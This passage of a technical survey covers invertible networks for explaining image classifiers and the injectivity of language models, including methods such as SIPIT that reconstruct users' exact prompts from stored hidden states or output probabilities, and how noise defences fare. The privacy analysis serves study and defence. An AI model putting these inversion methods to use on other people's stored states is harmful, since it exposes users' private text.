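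In both tests the diffusion model supplied nearly everything in the picture, since 40 or 1,000 scores cannot specify the 196,608 numbers in a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The guarantees also apply only to networks built from these blocks, so studying an existing classifier requires training such a network to imitate it, and the imitation may ignore different things from the original.

*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) defines a pseudo-inverse for feature vectors that correspond to no input. The pseudo-inverse first moves the vector to a nearby one that the network can produce, then inverts the new vector. In practice, a second network can learn both steps by minimising reconstruction error, much like Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder, so its output again depends partly on the training data. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) applies the right-inverse idea to image editing with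 an existing encoder, without further training.

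## Explaining decisions through the inverse

Changing an image while keeping its scores fixed shows what a classifier ignores, but explaining a decision requires a change that alters the decision. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that receives a different decision, such as a photograph of a smiling face altered until a classifier no longer labels it "smiling". If a classifier has an invertible body and a linear head, a formula can produce the counterfactual directly, whereas an ordinary classifier requires a search that can easily end in adversarial noise.

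### From the boundary back to an input

Suppose there are two classes and the head computes a single score, w · z + b, from the feature vector z. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which may be a complicated curved surface in input space. In feature space, the boundary and every other surface of equal score are flat. If the body is bijective, we can map any point on these surfaces back to its input and inspect it.

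Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Explanation and Feature Importance for Invertible Networks*, turn this into a method with four steps:

1. Run the input x through the body to obtain z.
2. Move z straight towards the boundary until it gets there. The nearest boundary point is z_p = z − w(w · z + b)/‖w‖².
3. Run z_p backwards to obtain an input x_p.
4. Take the difference x − x_p as the explanation.

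With more than two classes, w is the difference between the weights of the two classes being compared, and b is the difference between their biases. A third class may score higher at x_p than the two tied classes, so it is worth running x_p forward through the network to check.

Zhuang and colleagues applied the method to an MNIST classifier with over 99% accuracy, using the two most probable classes for each digit. As an 8 moved towards the boundary with 3, its left half faded, and as a 7 moved towards the boundary with 2, a line appeared at the bottom. Both changes make sense to a person, but they are selected examples from an easy dataset. To check the inverse, Zhuang and colleagues reconstructed unaltered CIFAR-10 images with an error of about 10⁻⁶, but this does not establish that the inverse is stable at boundary points.

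### How the inverse shapes the explanation

For example, a head with weights (3, 4) and bias −5 gives an input with features (3, 4) a score of 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since ‖w‖² is 25, step 2 subtracts 20/25 = 0.8 times the weights from the features, which gives the boundary point (0.6, 0.8). The two features change by similar amounts, 2.4 and 3.2.

Now suppose the body leaves the first input unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1. The original input is then (3, 40), and the boundary point maps back to (0.6, 8). The explanation is the difference, (2.4, 32), so the second input appears to matter 13 times as much as the first, although the second feature changed only 1.3 times as much. The extra factor of ten comes from the inverse, which is less stable in the second direction.

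The boundary also contains inputs closer to the original than (0.6, 8). In terms of the inputs, the score is 3x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 5, and the nearest input with a score of zero is about (−3.55, 39.13). It is 6.6 away from the original, compared with 32.1 for (0.6, 8), and nearly all of the change is in the first input. The two explanations therefore give different inputs as the main reason for the same decision.

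We can bound this discrepancy. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the body, M that of its inverse, and d the distance from z to the boundary in feature space. Every input on the boundary is at least d/L away from x, and x_p is at most Md away, so x_p is at most LM times as far from x as the nearest boundary input. In the example, LM is 10 and the actual ratio is 4.9. LM is always at least as large as the condition number at any input. The condition number exceeded 100 even in the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Behrmann and colleagues stabilised with penalties, so the bound is too large to be much use.

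The method can also give different explanations for two classifiers that agree on every input. If the body leaves both inputs unchanged and the head has weights (3, 0.4), every input gets the same score as before, but the method now returns (−3.55, 39.13). The explanation therefore depends on how training happened to divide the computation between body and head.

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, report a related effect in pretrained networks. When they kept the features fixed and varied only the linear head, accuracy hardly changed but the counterfactuals did. They attribute the variation to how close the boundary is to the data and whether real examples lie near the point where the decision changes.

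There is a case for letting the inverse stretch some directions more than others. Let J be the body's Jacobian and ∇f the gradient of the score with respect to the input. A small step along w in feature space changes the input in the direction

J⁻¹(J⁻¹)ᵀ∇f,

so a direction with singular value σ is weighted by 1/σ². In the example, this turns the gradient (3, 0.4) into (3, 40). If the body is a normalising flow, its inverse stretches most in the directions in which real images vary most. Suppose that the second input varies ten times as widely in the data as the first, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Measured in standard deviations, the inverted boundary point is 4 away and the other point about 6.6. By that measure, (0.6, 8) is the smaller and more plausible change.

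For this reason, *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Muller, 2024) takes gradient steps in the feature space of a flow. These steps stay close to realistic images, while the same steps in pixel space tend to produce adversarial examples. The same reasoning does not apply to a body trained only to classify, because it may have compressed a direction for reasons unrelated to how images vary.

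Anyone who publishes such an explanation should therefore report the singular values of the body's Jacobian at both x and x_p, and how the body was trained. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a large change in some pixels comes from the head's weights or from a direction in which the inverse is unstable.

### Ranking the inputs

The difference x − x_p shows how far each input moved, but not how much each movement affected the score. For a linear classifier, the contribution of input i is its weight times its movement, and the contributions add up to the score. Zhuang and colleagues extend this to a nonlinear network with a first-order Taylor expansion, which is a local linearisation at x_p:

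f(x) ≈ f(x_p) + ∇f(x_p) · (x − x_p).

The first term is zero because x_p lies on the boundary. They define the importance of each input as the absolute value of its part of the second term.

In the example, the gradient is (3, 0.4) and the movement is (2.4, 32), so the importances are 7.2 and 12.8. They add up to the score of 20 and equal the contributions of the two features. The factor of 0.1 in the gradient cancels the factor of 10 in the movement, so the second input accounts for 64% of the total instead of 93%. But the ranking still depends on the choice of boundary point. With the nearest input on the boundary, the importances would be 19.65 and 0.35.

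The approximation can be poor when the body is curved. Suppose the body cubes a single input and the head subtracts 1. The input 2 has a score of 7, and the boundary is at 1. The only input must account for the whole score, so its importance should be 7, but the gradient at the boundary gives 3 and the gradient at the input gives 12. The older method of integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path between the two points and gives exactly 7. The error of the Taylor formula usually grows with the distance between x and x_p, and an unstable inverse can make that distance very large.

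Zhuang and colleagues tested the ranking on artificial data with ten variables, only three of which were informative. The method selected the right three, and so did a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees.

### Looking for signs of autism in brain scans

*Invertible Network for Classification and Biomarker Selection for ASD* (Zhuang, Dvornek et al., 2019) applied the method to autism spectrum disorder (ASD). It used the ABIDE dataset, which contains functional MRI scans of 530 people with ASD and 505 without. For each person, it divided the brain into 200 regions and computed the correlation between the activity of every pair of regions, which gave 19,900 numbers. The classifier had two coupling blocks followed by a linear head.

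The invertible network's accuracy was 71% in ten-fold cross-validation, compared with 70% for an earlier deep network, 68% for an ordinary two-layer network, and 51% for always guessing ASD. Its one-point lead over the earlier deep network amounts to about ten of the 1,035 people, too few to show that it is better. The results do suggest that invertibility reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all, on this task.

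To find biomarkers, Zhuang and colleagues averaged each connection's importance over the whole dataset, this time using the gradient at the input instead of at the boundary. The top 20 connections involved regions that earlier research had linked to autism, such as the superior temporal gyrus and the insular cortex. In their plot of the three most important connections, the raw values of the two groups overlapped almost completely, but the explanations x − x_p separated the groups.

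The separation in these plots may show only that the classifier's scores separate the groups. For a linear classifier, each person's explanation is the weight vector w multiplied by that person's score and divided by ‖w‖². The explanation for any connection with a non-zero weight therefore changes sign with the predicted class, however little that connection contributes.

A better test was to predict symptom severity on the Social Responsiveness Scale. Zhuang and colleagues trained a linear regression model on all the connections, and then on only the most important 10%. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured scores.

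| Score | All connections | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Awareness | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Cognition | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Communication | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Motivation | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Mannerisms | 0.22 | 0.32 |

The selected connections did better on every score, but the predictions were still weak, since a correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation. Connections selected by random forest did much worse, though that comparison also used a different regression model. Because the importance was averaged over the whole dataset, the people used to test the regression also influenced the choice of connections. A convincing biomarker would have to predict well in people whose data were not used to select it.

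### Classifiers that model each class

A generative classifier estimates how likely an image is under each class and picks the class with the highest likelihood. Mackowiak, Ardizzone and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, built one for ImageNet from affine coupling blocks, with a layout close to that of a 50-layer ResNet. Training pushes the features of each class towards a bell curve with its own centre μ and the same width in every direction. When all classes are equally common, an image belongs to the class with the nearest centre. The boundary between two classes p and q is again flat, because ‖z‖² cancels in

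‖z − μ_p‖² − ‖z − μ_q‖².

The setting β determines how much training favours classification over modelling the images, and the table shows its effect. Detection measures how well the likelihoods distinguish corrupted images from ordinary ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Overconfidence measures how often very confident predictions are wrong, so lower is better.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Overconfidence | Detection |
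|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 3.87 | 67.9 |
| β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 4.13 | 73.6 |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 | 4.73 | 65.9 |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 4.94 | 55.8 |
| Classification only | 76.3% | 47.01 | 5.12 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | 6.75 | – |

The most accurate invertible model is only 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet, though it has about twice as many parameters and needs twice as much computation. But at that setting, its likelihoods are worse than chance at detecting corrupted images. The setting with the best detection lowers accuracy by 5.7 points.

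The probabilities of an ordinary classifier always add up to one, so an even split between two classes could mean that the image fits both or neither. The image's distances to the class centres distinguish these cases. The distances between the centres also show which classes the model treats as similar. For tabby cats and tiger cats, the distance between the centres implies an expected uncertainty of about 20%.

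Mackowiak and colleagues also produce heatmaps without a separate method. The final features lie on a 7 by 7 grid, and an invertible transform that preserves distances replaces the usual averaging. The squared distance to a class centre is therefore a sum of 49 parts, one per position. In one photograph, the evidence for "bow tie" and "sunglasses" was concentrated in the right places, while the evidence for "suit" was spread over a large area. The sum is exact, but the locations are approximate because the features at each position can in principle depend on the entire image.

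The invertible models lacked some of the benefits that earlier researchers had expected based on good performance on small datasets. They misclassified corrupted images more often than the ResNet did, and adversarial attacks still succeeded, although the attacks needed changes about twice as large.

### Counterfactuals beyond the boundary

An image on the boundary can be hard to interpret. Halfway between a cat and a dog, the ears may look like neither. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *ECINN*, therefore produce two counterfactuals for each image, one on the boundary and one well past it. They use generative classifiers of the same kind and compute

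x̂ = F⁻¹(F(x) + αΔ),

where Δ is the average feature vector of training images classified as the target class minus the average for the current class. They expect properties unrelated to the class, such as the background, to cancel out in the averages.

A formula gives the value α₀ that puts the first image exactly on the boundary. The second image uses α₁ = 0.8 + α₀/2, which worked in the experiments but isn't guaranteed to work, because when α₀ is greater than 1.6, α₁ is smaller than α₀ and the image does not reach the boundary. Each counterfactual takes one forward and one inverse pass, while the default settings of an earlier method allow up to a thousand runs of the classifier.

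One of their experiments has a known right answer. They gave every MNIST image a random label, indicated by a white dot in one of ten pixels in the top left corner, so the digit was irrelevant. The counterfactuals moved the dot and left the digit unchanged, and the images on the boundary had almost no dot. This is good evidence that the method can isolate the relevant pixels, at least when they are separate from the rest of the picture.

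On face photographs, the counterfactuals added or removed smiles and mostly kept the hair and background. Some looked unrealistic, particularly when a mouth had to open or close. The classifiers' error rates ranged from 0.8 percentage points lower to 1.8 percentage points higher than those of Inception-V3, a conventional network.

Subtracting the original from the counterfactual gives a heatmap. For the "lipstick" label, the heatmap covered the whole face and was almost identical to the one for "heavy makeup". Hvilshøj and colleagues conclude that the lipstick classifier had learned to detect makeup in general. That is plausible, since the two labels usually occur together, but the averages could also produce this heatmap. Any part of Δ parallel to the decision boundary changes the image without favouring either class, so some highlighted pixels may have no effect on the decision.

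More recent methods often apply the invertible network to a compressed version of the image. In *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025), an encoder compresses each galaxy image into a vector, and an invertible flow maps these vectors so that the boundary between two classes is flat. To construct a counterfactual, the method moves a mapped vector across the boundary, inverts the flow and decodes the result. The flow is exactly invertible but the encoder is not, so some of the detail in the counterfactual image may come from the decoder. Training also includes a penalty meant to keep the encoder Lipschitz continuous, but the penalty compares two distributions, which does not by itself limit how steep the encoder can be.

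*HyConEx* (2025) combines a normalising flow with a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another, and returns a prediction and its counterfactuals in a single forward pass. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* (2026) use flow matching, in which a network learns the direction and speed at which to move points to turn one distribution into another. *LeapFactual* argues that heatmaps show where the relevant features are but not what about them matters, such as their pattern. Counterfactuals can show this pattern, but a realistic image can still hide what the classifier uses, in which case a cruder image that reveals it is more informative.

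### Do these explanations help people?

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, tested whether counterfactuals from an invertible network help people work out what a classifier is using. They created images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", which differ in leg position. In ambiguous cases, the animal's colour also helped predict the class. The shape of the blocks was correlated with the class but gave no extra information, and the background and posture were unrelated to it.

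The classifier had an invertible body and a linear head, and its accuracy was 96.7%. By changing one attribute at a time, Sixt and colleagues could measure each attribute's real influence. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of decisions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for shape and 2.6% for background. The effects of background had no consistent direction, so the researchers counted it as irrelevant.

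Sixt and colleagues made the counterfactuals by moving the features along the head's weight vector, z + αw, which changes the score by α‖w‖². In the earlier example, α = −0.8 would move the features exactly onto the decision boundary. They consider the main advantage of an invertible network to be the exact match between the function that generates the images and the one that classifies them.

They randomly assigned 240 participants to three equal groups. One group saw rows of counterfactuals. Another saw highlighted image regions for "concepts" that an algorithm had found in the network's features. The baseline group saw only a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by the classifier's score. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right half the time. After exclusions, 192 people remained. The table gives the percentage of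 correct answers.

| Attribute | Counterfactuals | Sorted images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 100.0 | 85.9 | 45.8 |
| Colour | 82.3 | 59.2 | 32.2 |
| Shape | 90.3 | 93.0 | 32.2 |
| Background | 79.0 | 95.8 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 71.0 | 70.4 | 32.2 |
| Overall | 84.5 | 80.8 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and sorted images was not statistically significant (P = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people judge the legs and also colour, the bias they found hardest to notice in the grid, but made them worse at judging the background. These results for single attributes are less certain because Sixt and colleagues had planned only the overall comparison in advance.

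The errors about the background can be traced to slight changes that the counterfactuals made to it. A separate network trained to measure the attributes found an average change of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.440 for colour and 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing the background change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. An exact inverse reproduces every consequence of a step in feature space, including changes that do not affect the decision. If the inverse is unstable, even a tiny step can make such changes visible.

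The study used artificial images and one classifier, so results on photographs could differ. It still sets a useful standard, because the sorted grid needs no invertible network. Any claim that an inverse makes a classifier easier to understand should include a comparison with a similarly simple method.

### The problem of unnamed features

Exact invertibility does not determine what the individual features are, let alone what they mean. Suppose we rotate the feature vector with an orthogonal matrix Q and rotate the head's weights to match. The body is still invertible, its inverse is just as stable and every score is unchanged, but each new feature is a mixture of the old ones. If one of the old features represented colour, probably none of the new ones does.

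*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (2020) gives a reason to expect such mixtures in ordinary networks too. Spreading information over many features makes a network more robust, but people then can't attach a meaning to any single feature.

Boundary projection avoids part of the problem because it never uses features one at a time. Rotating the features also rotates the boundary point, and the rotated body's inverse returns the same input as before. The explanation is a picture, which a person can judge without knowing what any feature represents. But a person still has to describe the change in words and can get it wrong, as the participants who misjudged the background did. The method also provides only one comparison for one input, not a general description of the classifier.

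A fuller solution is to translate the features into concepts with a second invertible network. Suppose a classifier has the features a = size + colour and b = size − colour. Neither feature has a simple name, but (a + b)/2 is the size and (a − b)/2 is the colour. To increase the colour by 1, we add 1 to a and subtract 1 from b. The translation has to be bijective so that every edit to a concept corresponds to exactly one edit to the original features. In the 2020 paper, a user can define a concept by sketching just two images. The method works with existing classifiers, which do not have to be invertible.

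*Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) applies the same idea to the information a classifier discards. It uses invertible networks to recover an existing classifier's invariances and express them in terms people can understand, without retraining the classifier.

A bijective translation of thousands of features into concepts needs thousands of outputs, and people will name only a few of them. The chosen concepts may also differ from the distinctions that the head relies on. We can check this by editing one concept, translating the result back into features and measuring how much the score changes. This test can be misleading if the translation network's inverse is unstable, because a small edit to a concept can then cause a large change in the features.

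## Recovering text from a language model's hidden states

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up text. Given a sequence of tokens, called a prompt, it scores every token that could come next. Its body computes a feature vector, called a hidden state, for each position in the prompt. Its head computes the scores from the hidden state at the last position.

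The earlier arguments treated an image as a point in a continuous space, but prompts form a finite set because a model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. Brouwer's theorem does not apply to a finite set, so a network that is not invertible on continuous inputs can still give every prompt its own hidden state.

For example, the map f(x, y) = x + √2·y sends the points (0, 0) and (√2, −1) to the same number. But if x and y must be whole numbers, no two points give the same number, because √2 would then be a ratio of whole numbers, which it isn't. The outputs can still be very close. The two closest outputs differ by 0.071 when x and y run from 0 to 9, and by only 0.005 when they run from 0 to 99.

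### The injectivity theorem

Several components of a transformer lose information on continuous inputs, including its normalisation layers. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore calls language models invertible only in a restricted sense, when the inputs are language. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a precise result of this kind. It applies to decoder-only transformers, in which each hidden state depends only on the current token and earlier ones. The main assumptions are:

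- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near each point. The activation functions GELU and SiLU qualify, but the ReLU does not.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

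Under these assumptions, with probability one, any two different prompts have different hidden states at the last position. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, use real-analytic activation functions.

The earlier map illustrates the idea of the proof if we replace √2 with a weight w. Two different points with whole-number coordinates have the same output for at most one value of w, and a random w almost surely differs from that value. For a transformer, the squared distance between the states of two prompts is a real-analytic function of all the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero.

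We can exclude the first case by finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, we can switch off everything except the token and position embeddings, the vectors that represent each token and its place. If they differ only at earlier positions, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the set of weights that make at least one pair collide still has zero volume.

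Training could cause collisions only by mapping a region of positive volume into that thin set. A gradient step changes the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. The determinant of this step's Jacobian is also real-analytic. When all the weights are zero, it equals (1 − η²‖u‖²)ᵈ, where d is the number of features and u is the difference between a uniform prediction and the target. The length of u is below 1, so this value is positive, and the determinant can vanish only on a set of volume zero. The weights therefore still have a density after each step.

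*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the last-token state at every layer. It also argues that the result covers Adam, a common training method, but excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are also common.

More fundamentally, the theorem concerns real numbers, and a computer can store only finitely many weight settings, a set that itself has volume zero. The number of possible hidden states is also finite. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits in a 16-bit format. Choosing one of about 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so specifying a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about 68,000 bits. There are more such prompts than possible last states, so some of them must share a last state. Most of these prompts would be meaningless strings.

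### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last hidden states of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, other text collections and Python code, about 5 billion pairs in all. They tested models from the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families and the four models below. No two states came within their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. The table gives the smallest distances.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
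|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end. In a harder test, they appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states. They report more than 343 billion comparisons per model, again with no collisions. That number fits Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give only about 13 billion pairs with the same prefix.

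The smallest distance in a sample of prompts is only an upper bound on the smallest distance over all prompts. Von Strauss found that distances grow with depth because the hidden-state vectors become longer. After rescaling by a typical length, the separation stayed roughly constant across layers, so the growth is weak evidence for Nikolaou and colleagues' interpretation that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts.

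Another test used 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox jumping over a lazy dog. The next word was always "dog", but the last-layer states in Mistral-7B were all at least 3.49 apart. The states therefore preserve differences between the passages that do not affect the next word.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the hidden states still contain a fact about the prompt even when a probe, a small classifier trained on those states, fails to find it. But the theorem also holds for a transformer with random weights, so injectivity is not evidence that a model has learned to use the information.

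### Recovering one token at a time

The reconstruction algorithm, SIPIT, requires the model's weights and one layer's hidden states at every position. It starts with the first token, whose state depends on no other token. It tries a candidate from the vocabulary, runs it through the model and compares the result with the observed state. When the two match, it accepts the candidate and moves to the next position, using the recovered tokens as the prefix.

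Recovering a 20-token prompt this way takes at most about a million tests with GPT-2's vocabulary, even though there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. To find the right token sooner, SIPIT replaces the unknown token with a continuous vector and takes gradient steps to reduce the mismatch with the observed hidden state. After each step, it tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the vector.

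On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Testing candidates in random order also recovered every prompt but took 3,890 seconds. On larger models, SIPIT took an average of 73 seconds for Mistral-7B and 345 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large. For both models, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, choose a token only after the gradient search has finished. Their method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% with more steps and up to 10,000 candidates per position. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

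However, their method's mistakes can be detected. After a wrong token, the mismatch with the observed states rises sharply and stays high, because every later comparison uses the wrong prefix. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones. Most errors involved common function words whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The wrong tokens did not reproduce the observed states, so these errors came from the search rather than from collisions.

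### Stability as a margin

Because text is discrete, the recovered token is exactly right unless the error in the hidden state is large enough to change which token is chosen.

Let h(π, v) be the hidden state for token v after the prefix π. The separation margin is the smallest distance between the states of two different candidates:

Δ = min ‖h(π, v) − h(π, v′)‖ over all v ≠ v′.

If the observed state has an error shorter than Δ/2, the true token remains the closest candidate.

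Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, A and B, whose states are 0.02 apart, and the true token is A. An error of 0.009 leaves the observed state 0.009 from A and, by the triangle inequality, at least 0.011 from B. The same reasoning shows that A stays the closest candidate for any error below 0.01. An error of 0.012 directly towards B leaves the observed state 0.012 from A but 0.008 from B, so the closest candidate is B, the wrong token.

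SIPIT accepts the first candidate within a chosen tolerance. In the example, with a tolerance of 0.015 and an error of 0.009 towards B, both candidates would pass, and SIPIT would accept whichever it tried first. The guarantee requires a tolerance at least as large as the error but smaller than Δ/2. Since Δ is usually unknown, Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token matches.

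Half the margin is a worst-case limit, for an error that points straight at B. In the 768 dimensions of a GPT-2 Small state, a random error typically has only about 1/28 of its length in that direction, so a random error of 0.1 would usually leave the state closer to A than to B. With thousands of candidates, though, there is a greater chance that one of them ends up closer than A.

Nikolaou and colleagues measured margins directly for 100 prompts on GPT-2 Small, each with 1,000 possible next tokens. The smallest distance, averaged over the prompts, rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the last. Testing the full vocabulary, which has about 50 times as many tokens, could only reduce these margins.

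### Rounding, quantisation and noise

Rounding a state to half precision moves it by at most about 0.05% of its length. The smallest first-layer distance measured in Llama-3.1-8B is 0.001. If a margin were that small, rounding would be guaranteed to move a state by less than half the margin only if the state's length were below about 1.

Quantisation stores numbers in a coarser format, such as four or eight bits, and its effect depends on which numbers it changes. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of three models and found no collisions. They claim that this more than doubled the smallest distances between hidden states. Their 8-bit results support this, but with 4-bit weights the smallest distance rose only from 1.27 to 2.28 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.14 to 1.75 in Mistral-7B. The full-precision value for Llama is about twice the 0.620 in their main comparison, so small differences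 between these figures mean little.

SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from the hidden states of each of two models with 4-bit weights. This is weak evidence of resistance to noise if the same quantised model produced those states and tested the candidates, because the same rounding would then affect both the original states and the candidates' states.

Quantising the hidden states is more damaging, because it can round two different states to the same value. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions with 8-bit states but a few with 4-bit states, mostly in deeper layers. He also divided the distance between two states by the number of positions at which their prompts differ. The lowest values of this ratio fell with coarser quantisation and with longer prompts, so the pairs that were hardest to tell apart became easier to confuse.

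These margins matter for privacy because some systems store hidden states or send them to another computer. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that such systems handle the user's exact text and should be subject to the same data-protection requirements as systems that store the prompt. Their experiments support this when the recipient has the model's weights and the unaltered hidden states at every position.

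Adding a fixed amount of noise to hidden states, as a defence, protects some models better than others. *DeepInvert* (2026) examines a defence whose noise has an average size of 0.056 per number. The hidden-state values have an average size of 0.366 in LLaMA3-8B, 6.5 times that of the noise, and 0.084 in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.5 times that of the noise. Attacks were accordingly less successful on the Qwen model. In a LLaMA state of 4,096 numbers, this noise has a length of at least 3.6, far more than half the smallest distances in the table. An attack can still succeed because most of the noise does not point towards another candidate.

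The direction of the noise also matters. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested noise concentrated in directions that hardly affect the model's predictions. Against trained decoders, this protected the text less than equal noise in all directions. The best attacker's token accuracy was 7.3% with the concentrated noise and 2.2% with the equal noise. The decoders hardly used the noisy directions, so most of the information they needed remained intact.

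### Surjective on vectors, injective on text

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers are almost always surjective as continuous maps. For nearly all weights, any sequence of output vectors is the output of some sequence of input vectors. The proof concerns blocks of the form

y = x + f(LN(x)),

where LN is layer normalisation and f is any continuous function, such as attention. The output of LN has limited length, so f(LN(x)) cannot be longer than some number M. To find an input for a given y, we look for a fixed point of the map that sends x to y − f(LN(x)). This map sends the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point in place, and that point is the required input.

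Invertible residual blocks lead to the same kind of equation, but their corrections are contractive, so Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one solution. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution but allows more than one. For example, x − 3 sin x takes every real value, but it equals 0 at both x = 0 and x ≈ ±2.28. The proof needs the residual connection and normalisation, since Jiang and Haghtalab show that softmax attention alone is not almost always surjective.

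This result does not contradict injectivity on text, because it allows continuous inputs as well as text. For example, x + √2·y reaches every real number when x and y can be any real numbers, but it never repeats a value when they are whole numbers. Similarly, a language model has a finite set of prompts, which can produce only finitely many hidden states. Almost every vector comes from some continuous input but from no text, so an edited hidden state usually has no corresponding prompt.

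Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors that made GPT-2 output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, written years after the model was trained. They therefore advise caution in treating an output as proof that a model memorised it, especially when the inputs are unusual. Their theorem does not prove that an ordinary prompt could produce the same sentence.

### Recovery from less information

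SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. Injectivity implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. Without the earlier states, an algorithm cannot confirm the first token before guessing the second.

Next-token probabilities come from the last state, so recovering text from them presents the same difficulty. GPT-2 Small's head turns 768 features into 50,257 scores, whereas an image classifier's head usually reduces the number of dimensions. Exact probabilities for the whole vocabulary would therefore normally determine the features that the head receives, but a service may reveal only the highest probabilities or only the generated text.

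Existing methods train a second network to guess the prompt. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) uses the probabilities for a single next token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) uses the probabilities from several generation steps. These probabilities depend on far fewer features than there are tokens in the vocabulary, so a linear map can compress them without loss. The table shows how often each approach recovered the exact prompt. The models and prompts differ between rows, so small differences in recovery rate are not meaningful.

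| Information available | Source | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at every position | Nikolaou and colleagues | 100% of 20-token prompts |
| Hidden state at the last position | *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* | 0% of 32-token prefixes |
| Probabilities for one next token | *Language Model Inversion* | 27% |
| Probabilities over several steps | Nazir and Finlayson | 60% in one test, up from 17% for earlier methods |

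The 0% result shows only that the trained decoders failed, and the last state may still contain the information. Different prompts can produce the same response, so the generated text alone may not be enough to determine the original prompt. *PTP* (2026) therefore accepts any prompt whose responses match the observed text within a tolerance, even if the user wrote a different one.
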